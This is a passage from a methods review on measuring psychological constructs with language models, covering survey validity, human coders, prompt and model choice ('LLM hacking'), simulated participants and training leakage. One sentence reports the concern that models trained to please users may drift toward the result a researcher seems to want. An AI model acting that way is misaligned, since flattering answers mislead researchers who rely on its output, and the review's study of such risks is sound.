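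The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, but the scores correlated only weakly with the survey answers (0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability). There is also little evidence of discriminant validity, because the rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey answer about explainability (0.16) as with the answer about rights (0.18).

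The gap between text and survey varied with the type of organisation. Business associations expressed much more concern in their submissions, relative to the other participants, than in their survey answers. Public authorities did the reverse, though only 15 of them took part. A study that used the text scores to compare how worried different organisations are would therefore suffer from differential error. Correcting the scores with the survey answers would remove the bias but barely reduce the number of survey answers needed. With a correlation of 0.18, adding the text scores to 348 survey answers estimates an average about as precisely as 360 survey answers alone.

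Batzdorfer and Santagiustina themselves give the most natural reply, that public text and survey answers may measure different things. Organisations write submissions to regulators for several audiences, and a trade association may stress risks to look responsible or to promote a policy. If a theory is about how organisations present themselves in public, the text is the right evidence and should not be judged against the survey. The researchers therefore treat neither source as the truth.

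The two procedures also measured different things. The model judged whether the text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. An organisation could discuss safety at length because the consultation invited it to. The researchers later told the model to predict the survey answers, and gave it a more detailed scale and worked examples, but the correlations remained between 0.05 and 0.16. They did not keep adjusting the prompt until the scores matched the survey. They argue that even a match on new submissions would show only that the scores had been fitted to the survey, which has faults of its own. For instance, if most respondents chose the highest answers, there was little variation for any score to predict.

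The result is good evidence that repeated runs of a model provide no evidence of validity. It is less informative about agreement with human coders, because the study had none. Trained people scoring the submissions might have agreed closely with Qwen3.5 and matched the survey just as badly, in which case the submissions would be a poor guide to the survey answers. Or they might have matched the survey much better, in which case the problem would be the model's scoring. Having people code even 100 of the 348 submissions would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

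### How good a standard are human coders?

Defenders of language models point out that human coders are an imperfect standard. Bulla and colleagues say that low agreement between coders weakens the usual benchmark for moral content, so they scored individual people and models in the same way. Rathje and colleagues also call human judgment an imperfect gold standard, and add that they did not test whether GPT can detect what a writer actually feels.

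How researchers settle disagreements between coders also affects the results. Skórski and Landowska counted a moral foundation as present if any coder had marked it. That rule adds doubtful cases to the standard, so a model that labels only clear cases will appear to miss a lot of moral content, which is their main criticism of models. Removing ambiguous comments, as they say Bulla and colleagues did, makes the task easier. Both approaches are defensible, but they can give the same model quite different scores.

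Agreement also depends on who the coders are. Abdurahman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's odds of agreeing with a coder about a post were 142% higher if the coder was individualistic and 30% lower if the coder was collectivistic. A team that recruited different coders could therefore have reported a different level of agreement for the same model and posts. When researchers test a theory about cultural differences in moral judgment, their choice of coders could influence the conclusion.

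Coders make mistakes, which weakens both sides' arguments. A model that disagrees with them may be right, as Ziems and colleagues found when they reread disputed emotion labels, but a model that agrees with them may also be wrong. Still, Pita's view that agreement is evidence only of reliability seems too strict. If researchers have shown that their coders can tell care from mere sadness, and many of the test texts express one without the other, then a model that matches the coders has passed a test that a model relying on a simple shortcut would fail. Agreement is much weaker evidence of validity if nobody has examined the coders' labels and surface cues usually work in the test texts.

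### Breaking "care" into questions

Pita's remedy, grain calibration, replaces the single judgment with several smaller ones that a researcher can inspect. The "grain" is how finely the researcher divides the construct.

1. The researcher takes the components from the theory: a being is suffering, the suffering matters morally, and the writer takes a stance on it.
2. Each component becomes a yes-or-no question, or clause. The first asks whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability. The second asks whether the welfare of a being that can suffer is at stake, which is meant to exclude mere negative feeling. The third asks whether the writer evaluates the suffering, which excludes a clinical report of an injury.
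3. The model answers each question and quotes the words in the text that justify the answer.
4. A stated rule combines the three answers into a label. Pita suggests a logistic regression, which gives each answer a weight and turns the total into a probability.
5. The researcher compares the weights with the theory. If an essential question has almost no weight, the researcher rewrites the question or divides the construct differently, fits the rule again and repeats the check.

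Skórski and Landowska give "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" as an example of care. The answer to all three questions would be yes, and the model could quote "children separated from families" for the first two and "My heart breaks" for the third. For an invented medical note, "The boy has a broken wrist and is in pain", the third answer would be no.

The weights are supposed to reveal whether a rule relies on a shortcut. Suppose the fitted rule starts at −5 and adds 2 for a yes to the first question, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. The border post totals 2, which the logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) converts to a probability of 0.88. The medical note totals −1, or 0.27. A different rule might start at −3, add 5 for any mention of suffering and ignore the other two answers, which would give both texts 0.88. On a set of posts in which almost everyone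 who mentions suffering also condemns it, the two rules would agree with human coders about equally well, but only the first uses the theory's definition of care.

#### Has anyone tested it?

Pita's paper contains no new data. The demonstration on moral foundations is left for a forthcoming paper, so there is no evidence yet that the procedure produces better measures than a single well-written prompt.

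Pita cites one result as a sign that dividing a task helps. Matz and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each date on 13 indicators, such as humour and flirtation, and together these explained about twice as much of the variation in the outcome as the model's direct prediction. But the direct prediction's correlation of 0.12 corresponds to only about 1.4% of the variation, so twice as much is still very little. The indicators came from GPT-4's own explanations rather than from a theory, and the researchers appear to have fitted the weights to the same dates they used to measure the improvement. Abdurahman and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT did better when it predicted questionnaire items one at a time is closer to Pita's idea, because psychologists had written those items to cover the construct.

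Quoting evidence also solves only part of the problem. A quotation shows that the words are in the text and lets anyone check whether they support the answer. It does not show that they caused the answer, since a model may produce a "yes" first and then find a suitable phrase. Nobody can see how the model judges even a small question. Pita responds that the researcher should keep dividing the questions until the text's wording alone is enough to answer each one. That seems achievable for "does the text mention suffering?" but harder for "does the writer evaluate it?", which may depend on irony or on knowing the writer.

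#### Does agreement come back in?

Pita's abstract describes the rule as derived from theory, but in the procedure the researcher fits its weights to human codes. Pita denies that this amounts to maximising agreement, because the inputs are questions taken from the theory and the researcher judges the weights by the theory. This does differ from rewording a prompt until F1 rises, but the human codes still determine the weights. If the coders labelled every mention of suffering as care, the regression would put nearly all the weight on the first question and reproduce their shortcut.

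Pita foresees this and suggests that a mismatch between the weights and the theory could sometimes count against the coders. He calls this a hypothesis, and it holds only if there are independent reasons to trust the components. Without them, the researcher cannot tell whether the mismatch comes from the coders, the questions or the model's answers.

The weights also depend on the texts. If suffering and condemnation nearly always occur together in a collection, the regression cannot separate their contributions, and a slightly different sample could shift the weight from one to the other. Pita treats such overlap as a sign that the researcher has divided the construct wrongly, but it may only reflect what people post. If the researcher repeats the procedure until the theory can justify every weight, the final weights are poor evidence that the chosen version is right, because the researcher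 selected it for fitting the theory.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by fixing the rule before they see any human codes. For care, the theory as Pita presents it implies the rule that all three answers must be yes. Coders would then label a separate set of texts, including enough medical notes and accident reports to distinguish the construct from a shortcut, and the researcher would read the cases where the rule and the coders disagree. Agreement would still be some evidence of validity, but the coders could no longer influence the rule that their labels are meant to check.

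## Whether the choice of model and prompt decides the result

Two teams could apply Pita's three questions about care to the same posts and still get different labels because they used different models or worded the questions differently. The choices of model, wording and settings such as temperature are forks, meaning points where several options are defensible and may lead to different conclusions.

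The rule for reading the model's answers can also affect the result. A model told to label a post 1 or 0 for outrage may instead answer that it depends on whether the writer is joking. One team might drop that post, another might count it as 0, and a third might ask again. If people in one group joke more, the three rules will give that group different rates of outrage. Five models, five prompt wordings, two temperatures and three reading rules already give 150 ways to measure outrage.

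*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) separates agreement between models, between prompts, and between repeated runs of one model with one prompt. The near-perfect agreement that Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found was between repeated runs, so it is not evidence of what another model or prompt would have returned.

### How this differs from p-hacking

In ordinary p-hacking, a researcher tries different analyses of the same data, perhaps dropping outliers or adding control variables, until a result becomes significant. Changing the model or prompt instead changes the data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model or prompt, whether or not the researcher intended it.

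A sceptical reader can often expose p-hacking by reanalysing the published data. But if the data contain only the labels from the chosen model and prompt, a reanalysis will reproduce the result, and the reader would have to label the texts again to find the problem. Trying many models and prompts is also cheap. A team could in principle keep hiring new coders until it liked the labels, but Baumann and colleagues consider this too expensive to be practical. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* likewise attributes the risk in experiments on AI agents to their low cost combined with the many ways of evaluating them.

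Large samples do not prevent false results. When there is no real effect, each independent attempt at p-hacking has about a 5% chance of success, however many texts there are. When differential errors create a false gap, a larger sample makes it look more certain. The two problems also add up, since a researcher can choose the labels and then the analysis.

### Thirty-seven labelling tasks

Baumann and colleagues measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, on subjects such as political stance, politeness, hate speech and humour. They ran 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families on these tasks, with five to seven prompts per task. Where they could, they took the prompts from earlier studies or the original coding guidelines, and they added paraphrases. This produced 13 million labels.

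They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. Treating the human result as the truth, they counted four kinds of error:

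- Type I: the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not (a false positive).
- Type II: the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not (a missed effect).
- Type S, for sign: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- Type M, for magnitude: both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

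The overall rate of wrong conclusions is the average of the error rate where human labels showed no difference and the rate where they showed one. For GPT-4o, these rates were 26% and 36%, so the overall rate was 31%. The overall rate does not include Type M errors.

| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions overall | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
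| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The smallest models were hardly better than random labels overall. Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but Llama 70B produced false positives as often as the much smaller Llama 1B. All 18 models had false positive rates between 26% and 33%, compared with about 5% for a valid test at the usual significance threshold. When a model found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

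The risk also varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and framing. Accuracy only partly predicted the risk. On one task, some model and prompt combinations had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but still gave the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. Weighted F1 averages the scores for all categories in proportion to their size, so a high score on a common, easy category such as "no" can raise it a lot.

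### Why wording explains little and can still decide a result

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a researcher could deliberately get a particular wrong result by choosing among the models and prompts in their study. The researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hide 98.1% of the real differences, and reverse 68.3% of them. With only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and 68.1% of the real differences could be hidden.

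Yet when the team fitted a regression to find what predicted errors, prompt style accounted for almost none of the variation it explained. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57%, the task for 21%, how close the result was to the significance threshold for 10%, and F1 for 8%. Including worked examples accounted for 0.1%, and giving detailed rather than brief instructions for 0.01%.

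These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose each of ten prompts gives the wrong conclusion for 30% of hypotheses, and the errors are independent across prompts. The risk of error is then the same whichever prompt a researcher uses, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in errors. But the chance that at least one of the ten prompts gives the wrong conclusion for a given hypothesis is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. An honest researcher who picks one prompt has a 30% risk of error, while a dishonest one who tries all ten can nearly always find a wrong conclusion to report.

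The regression could also have missed effects of wording. It explained only 15% of the variation in errors, and it included only broad features of a prompt, so it could not show whether a particular paraphrase changed a particular result. It also included F1, so if a prompt improved results by making the labels more accurate, that gain counted as an effect of accuracy, not of the prompt.

The 94.4% figure comes from choosing among 18 models as well as among prompts, so it doesn't show how much a researcher could present as significant by paraphrasing prompts for one fixed model. Baumann and colleagues nonetheless write that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to present almost anything as significant.

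To test the effect of wording alone, Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.81 across the prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.39 to 0.76. The best prompt for GPT-4o mini was an instruction to examine the question's meaning and identify the expected type of answer. The worst was a question about what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. On a second task, judging the truth of political claims, the labels varied much less between prompts.

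Both models are small and old, and the types of answer are not psychological constructs. But the prompts that Liu quotes list the categories without defining them, as many prompts for constructs do. Taking the majority label across ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% and made the results far more stable. Majority voting removes errors that differ between prompts, but if every prompt leads the model to mistake swearing for outrage, the majority label will be wrong too.

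### Twenty-one remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small human-coded sample to reduce the risk. They chose the texts for people to code at random, by the model's stated uncertainty, or with a program that predicts where the model will be wrong. They then used the human labels alone, added them to the model's labels, or added them and corrected for the model's errors. Using human labels alone gives three methods, one for each way of choosing texts. They tested each of the other six combinations with a randomly chosen model, GPT-4o, and the model that did best on the human sample, which gives another 18.

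The method of choosing texts made little difference. Adding human labels to the model's labels without a correction left false positives at 30% to 38%, while using 100 human labels alone brought them down to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, one of the two corrections, reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced wrong conclusions by only about 4 percentage points.

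The team emphasizes that 100 human labels controlled false positives better than 100,000 model labels did. Controlling false positives is a low bar, since even random labels gave a false positive rate of only 8%. With 100 human labels, 50 per group, a researcher would detect a true difference between rates of 30% in one group and 40% in the other less than a fifth of the time. The more serious finding is that 1,000 human labels used alone led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, which was better on average than any method that used a model.

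That seems to contradict Ludwig and colleagues' finding that correction improves on the human labels alone. But they tested it on one task, whereas Baumann and colleagues averaged over many, including some on which the models did badly. The other correction that Baumann and colleagues tested, design-based supervised learning, also gives the model's labels full weight, so it loses precision when those labels are poor.

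The design also favours the human labels. It treated the result from all the human labels in a dataset as the truth, and in at least seven tasks a sample of 1,000 covered between 41% and 63% of the texts. The sample therefore made up a large part of the standard it was judged against and left relatively few texts for the model to add. A correction could help much more in a study of millions of posts. The finding still supports using human labels alone when a collection is small or the model does badly on the task.

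### How far to trust the error rates

The human labels are also open to question. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which coders disagreed, which makes the labels a more reliable standard but the collection less like a real one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, kept such texts. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them themselves, using the same instructions they gave to 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows for more than two coders. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64.

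The models had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. In those seven studies, the models matched a third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when those two disagreed. Small changes in the prompt also affected most models more on the texts that people disagreed about. Rewriting the instructions for one task raised the human coders' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 and improved the results of most of the recent models, although two small models did worse. So some of what looks like an effect of the model or prompt may come from unclear texts and definitions, which would also lead two human teams to different conclusions.

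Disagreement among coders cannot explain all the errors Baumann and colleagues found, because they had already removed the texts that divided coders. They also found no relation between coders' agreement on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions. But after they removed the disputed texts, agreement was perfect on many tasks, and so little variation made a relation hard to detect. Nakamura and colleagues compared labels rather than conclusions, and samples of 100 texts are too small to show whether a model's errors vary with a predictor.

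Counting a change in significance as a wrong conclusion exaggerates some small differences. Suppose people label 120 of 400 posts in one group and 94 of 400 in another as outraged, which gives a p-value of 0.04. If a model misses three of the 120, the p-value rises to 0.065, so three labels out of 800 have produced a Type II error. Baumann and colleagues found that the false positive rate approached 70% where the human result was just short of significance. But errors remained common far from the threshold, and borderline results alone do not explain the errors in effect size. Only 2.7% of the effects that GPT-4o correctly detected were within 10% of their true size.

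About half of the hypotheses also compared texts with and without a keyword such as "economy". The keyword is part of the model's input, so it can directly change the labels and make the errors differ between the two groups. Hypotheses about the writer's sex or party may be less vulnerable, though Ashwin and colleagues found errors related to such characteristics too.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, warn against treating the failure of one model or prompt as evidence that language models cannot do a task. The cause may be that particular model, safety training that makes it refuse, or the prompt. The 31% is an average over every prompt the team tried, so a researcher who first tests prompts on a human-coded sample may do better. The models could write only about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to reason before answering. The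 newest models tested date from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer errors. The study does not show how many fewer, or whether the false positive rate, which barely changed with model size, would fall.

### Two reanalyses from 2026

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reanalysed two published studies, changing only the model. The first was an experiment in which some of 5,494 American pupils received lessons meant to improve their writing. The estimated effect was 0.44 when trained raters scored the pupils' essays. Scores from eight openly available models always gave a positive and significant effect, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' (0.73) gave a modest effect. Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the largest effect and so came closest to the raters' result.

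The second study found that Russian state television was more likely to link officials to good economic news than to bad. Some of the eight models reproduced this, but two gave the opposite result, including Gemma 3 27B, which had come closest in the first study. The human result is not certain either, because the original labels came from crowd workers, and in Nakamura and colleagues' data crowd workers agreed with careful coders less than recent models did. But models that give opposite answers cannot both be right, and a researcher who ran only one would not have seen the disagreement.

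One response is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, applied it to a study that used a word list to test whether countries that trade more with China publish more news about it. All 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero. A finding that holds across all the combinations does not depend on any one choice, though it could still reflect an error that they all share. Linde and colleagues point out that deciding which combinations to include is also a choice that could affect the result. The problem is not new. They cite a comparison of 37 sentiment word lists in which changing the list could reverse a finding.

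### Simulated participants

Simulating participants adds more choices, such as how much to say about each person and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) used data from 85 people who had completed two scales. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The study simulated the same people with nine models, including GPT-5 mini, under 252 combinations of model, setting, personal detail and question format.

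The two scales correlated 0.26 among the real participants, but anywhere from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones. With samples of 85, chance alone would spread a couple of hundred such correlations over about 0.6, roughly half the observed range. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at temperature 0, zero at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A study of whether racial attitudes are linked to belief in a just world could therefore have reported a positive relation, a negative one, or none.

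No combination of model and prompt was good at everything. Those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between the scales. But the human correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed the human correlation by 0.26. Chance in the human sample therefore partly determined how accurate each combination appeared.

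Cummins also repeated a demonstration from *Out of One, Many*, which tested whether simulated answers reproduce how strongly characteristics such as religion, ideology and vote are related among real Americans. The original match between the human and simulated patterns was 0.72. Cummins used 500 of the survey's respondents and tried 66 combinations, of which 53 gave usable results. Among those 53, the match ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Most of the others failed because the models refused to guess someone's age, sex or race. Newer models showed no consistent advantage in either study.

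Choosing a model and prompt in advance, using part of the human data, seems to work when the human sample is large. Cummins chose a combination using half of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the first study, the combination gave a correlation of 0.169 in the half used to choose it, where the human figure was 0.165, but −0.02 in the other half, where the human figure was 0.357. The human correlation more than doubled between these halves of about 42 people, so it was too noisy to guide the choice. In the second study, with 250 people in each half, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

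## Whether the model predicts people or repeats what it has read

Cummins chose a model and prompt using half of the participants and tested that choice on the other half. This guarded against a choice that suited only the first half, but not against training text that already described the study. Textbooks, articles and blog posts report thousands of psychology experiments, along with the theories behind them. A model asked to play a participant in a well-known experiment may therefore give the answer the theory predicts because that answer is in its training text, even if people would respond differently.

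Ludwig and colleagues cite a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula that appears all over the web, but not (7/5)x + 31, which is no harder. Current models can probably do both. With a psychological finding, it is harder than with arithmetic to tell whether a model is predicting or repeating, because nobody can calculate the right answer.

A model that repeats a theory and a model that predicts people will give different results when the theory predicts an effect that people do not show. Cui, Li and Zhou's reruns of published experiments include many such cases. According to Hullman and colleagues, the simulations gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Repeating the theory's prediction would produce this pattern, but too little variation among the simulated participants would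 too. The figure therefore does not show which explanation is right.

A model might also work out the hypothesis from the prompt. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that models trained to please users will drift towards the result the researcher seems to want. Human participants do this too, which is why experimenters often hide the purpose of a study.

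### No training leakage

Suppose a researcher measures how often a model predicts people's responses in a sample of scenarios, and wants to know how well it would do in a wider population of scenarios. Ludwig and colleagues show that the measured accuracy is a fair estimate only if there is no training leakage. For a scenario in the training data, the bias depends on this quantity:

(chance that a scenario is in the training data if the researcher picked it) / (chance that it is in the training data at all) − 1

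A test overstates the model's accuracy if the scenarios the researcher chooses are more likely than others to be in its training data, and the model does better on scenarios it was trained on. If the choice of scenarios is unrelated to the training data, the test doesn't have this bias.

Suppose the training data cover 20% of the scenarios the researcher cares about. The model is right about 90% of those and 60% of the rest, so its accuracy across all the scenarios is 66%. The researcher tests it on well-known scenarios, 80% of which are in the training data. The quantity above is 0.8 / 0.2 − 1 = 3, and the measured accuracy is 84%.

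There are several ways to meet the condition, and each leaves something open.

| Approach | Why it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model released with fixed, public weights (its parameters) before the study appeared | The study cannot be in the training data | Earlier studies of the same effect can be |
| Use a model with documented or dated training data | The researcher can check what it contains | The models that best imitate people rarely come with such records |
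| Use results that nobody has made public | They were never available for training | The researcher has to know where the documents have been |
| Draw scenarios at random from a defined set | The choice is unrelated to the training data | The estimate applies only to that set |

Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton (2025) used random sampling. A researcher can define a set of economic games by varying features such as the number of players and the money at stake, then draw games from it at random. Manning and Horton used one part of their sample to choose the prompts and another to measure accuracy. The accuracy estimate is valid for the whole set even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, because memorised scenarios are as common in the sample as in the set. In the invented example, random sampling would give the correct figure of 66%. The model's accuracy on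 a new study, absent from the training data, would be 60%, which is the relevant figure for a theory about situations nobody has yet written up.

Researchers disagree about whether a developer's stated cut-off date for training data is enough to rule out that a model has already read a study. Hullman and colleagues accept studies that the researcher can verify are later than the cut-off. Ludwig and colleagues are stricter about closed models such as GPT and Claude, whose developers do not disclose the training data and may keep updating the models. They cite a test in which GPT-4o's results for the same prompt changed from month to month with no announced update. Researchers can also cause leakage themselves, because developers may train later models on text sent to a closed one.

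#### Asking a model to forget

Ludwig and colleagues tested for leakage directly. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It answered correctly for 91.2% of the bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. Always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate.

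A completion test gave better evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description, and it reproduced the rest word for word for 344 bills. When they told it to use no information from after the bill's introduction, it still did so for 330. In a similar test with 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, it completed 60 exactly without a date instruction and 73 with one. Telling a model to ignore what it was trained on therefore does not stop it from repeating that material.

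A psychologist could run the same test on the wording of a scenario or questionnaire. If the model completed a distinctive passage exactly, that would be strong evidence of leakage. Failure to do so would be only weak evidence against leakage, since a model can benefit from text it cannot reproduce.

### How rarely anyone checks

Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, published or posted by the end of May 2025, that compared simulated and human data. Only three had tested the model on data that could not have been in its training text.

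- Kozlowski and others (2024) used a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in October 2019 to simulate American liberals and conservatives during the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulated groups took the positions on masks, lockdowns and vaccine mandates that the real groups later took.
- Brand and others (2024) asked what people would pay for products that were not on sale, such as toothpaste in unusual flavours. The simulations did poorly, even after fine-tuning on survey data about ordinary flavours.
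- Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on unpublished experiments as well as on the 70 survey experiments described earlier. Theirs was the only one of the three to compare the model's predictions with human forecasts of the same results.

The unpublished experiments are the best evidence against simple recall. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation with the real effects, adjusted for sampling error, of 0.91 in the main set and 0.94 in the unpublished set.

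The model may still have been applying published theories, because a new experiment can test an old idea, such as the idea that people trust messages from their own party. Ordinary people who forecast the results reached 0.84, so common sense was enough to predict most of them. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt's team did not report how GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a good forecast would be most useful.

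The source of a good forecast matters a great deal to a researcher testing a theory, but hardly at all to one choosing which message to test next. If the model's prediction comes from the theory, its agreement with the theory is not independent evidence. Meeting the no-leakage condition does not remove this problem, because the condition concerns how accurately a test measures the model's performance, not how the model arrives at its answers.

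Unpublished studies also stop being a safe test for newer models once the results are public, because developers may train those models on the results. A test of a 2026 model therefore needs studies that are still unpublished now.

### Correlations that come from the wording

Overlap in meaning between survey items can also produce the results a theory predicts when all the participants are people. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) notes that anyone who agrees that "Today is Monday" will also agree that "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Similarly, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job". If the first item belongs to a job satisfaction scale and the second to a scale of intention to stay, the two scales will correlate. This will appear to confirm a theory that satisfied workers stay longer, although nobody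 has observed who stayed. As *Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains, researchers want items within a scale to overlap in meaning, but overlap between scales inflates the correlations that theories predict.

Arnulf and colleagues tested how well similarity in meaning between survey items explained the correlations between people's answers in four Norwegian surveys. They scored each pair of items for similarity with two text programs, both much older than today's language models. One had learned from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a database of word meanings.

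| Survey | People | Variation in item correlations explained by similarity | Explained when scale membership is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, at a financial company | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes, at a research agency | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes, in the armed forces | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Personality, among business students | 5,332 | 0.4% | |

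The paper's main claim, that the programs explained 60 to 86% of the variation, relies on the last column, where the regression also included which scales each pair of items came from. A regression with that information will reproduce the average correlation between any two scales however the items are worded, so the exact match that Arnulf and colleagues report is not evidence about wording.

The 79% also depends partly on theory. The programs treated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as nearly the same, so they could not predict negative correlations. The researchers therefore marked the similarity as negative when they paired an item from either of two scales describing passive or absent leadership with an item from the rest of the questionnaire. This correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations.

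Even so, wording explained a good deal. The respondents answered in Norwegian and the programs worked on English, so quirks of phrasing in one language cannot be the whole cause. In the research agency's data, leadership predicted how much effort people said they made, but not once the analysis included their motivation. Researchers usually take this to mean that good leadership works by motivating people. The similarity scores alone showed a compatible pattern.

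#### Predicting correlations before collecting them

Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, made their predictions before they had the answers, whereas Arnulf and colleagues fitted their regressions to answers they already had. Hommel and Arslan fine-tuned a small language model that turns sentences into embeddings so that it gave opposite statements negative similarity. They then trained it on about 74,000 correlations between questionnaire items from public datasets, mainly on personality. To prevent leakage, they kept every item used for testing out of the training set.

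The researchers uploaded the model's predictions for 246 items from many areas of psychology and then collected answers, keeping 387 people after exclusions. Because of a miscommunication, they uploaded only the predictions for pairs of items and did not freeze their code. They later revised some predictions after finding typing errors in one questionnaire. The predicted and observed correlations agreed at 0.59 across 30,135 pairs of items and 0.84 across pairs of scales, compared with 0.33 and 0.50 without the fine-tuning.

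Accuracy was lowest for attitudes, at 0.34, and highest for occupational psychology, at 0.75. Attitudes are central to social psychology, so wording may be less of a threat there than the overall figures suggest. Hommel and Arslan attribute part of the difference to attitude items correlating less with one another, which leaves less to predict.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that personality items can't be predicted from their text. In an earlier test on personality and related items, the model fine-tuned on people's answers to other items reached 0.71, while the untuned one reached only 0.19.

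All these figures describe which answers go together, not what anyone will answer. *Measuring the menu, not the food* points out that semantics cannot predict which score a person will choose at the start of a survey. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a related study in which GPT-4 predicted people's average answers to questionnaires. The researchers cautioned that this result does not establish that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

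### Text alone as a baseline

Liu (2026) calls the problem the "semantic confound" in *What are we really measuring?* and distinguishes three forms of it. Scales for different constructs may share wording, the same wording may mean different things to different people, and scores may reflect familiarity with how words are normally used. The article is theoretical, reports no new data, and promotes Liu's own measurement framework.

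Liu suggests suspecting a scale if a model trained only on patterns of words can reproduce at least 80% of the variation in responses. Liu calls this threshold provisional, and it is unclear which variation it refers to. Text alone cannot reproduce which people score high or low. If Liu means variation in the correlations between items or scales, Arnulf and colleagues' similarity scores explain at most 79%, just below the threshold, and Hommel and Arslan's predictions for scales explain 71%.

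The comparison is more useful without a threshold. Liu discusses a questionnaire on avoiding one's own emotions, with items such as "I'm afraid of my feelings". Its scores correlate highly with other self-reports of distress but only modestly with behavioural measures of avoidance. A researcher testing the theory that avoiding emotions causes distress could, before collecting any answers, have a text-only model predict the correlation between this questionnaire and a distress scale. If the model predicts 0.50 and people's answers give 0.55, the researcher could have expected the result from the wording.

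How much this weakens the evidence depends on how likely the result would be if the theory were false. Suppose a correlation of this size would appear 90% of the time if the theory were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Someone who began with even odds should be 90% confident in the theory after seeing that correlation. But if wording alone would produce the correlation 80% of the time even if the theory were false, their confidence should rise only to 53%.

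The result does not refute the theory, which predicted it. A good prediction from text also does not show that wording caused the correlation. People may write about avoidance and distress together because they occur together in life, and a model trained on their writing will learn that association. Liu accepts that a match does not make a scale invalid, but argues that it shifts the burden of proof to the researcher, who then has to show that the scale predicts something the wording does not, such as behaviour.

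The choice of model affects what a match means. Hommel and Arslan's fine-tuned model learned from people's answers, so a result that matches its prediction is unsurprising given both the wording and earlier surveys. The untuned model is closer to a baseline of wording alone, but some of its training text came from the web and may include questionnaires. Hommel and Arslan raise the same concern about OpenAI's embedding models, which were probably trained on pages that list a scale's items together.

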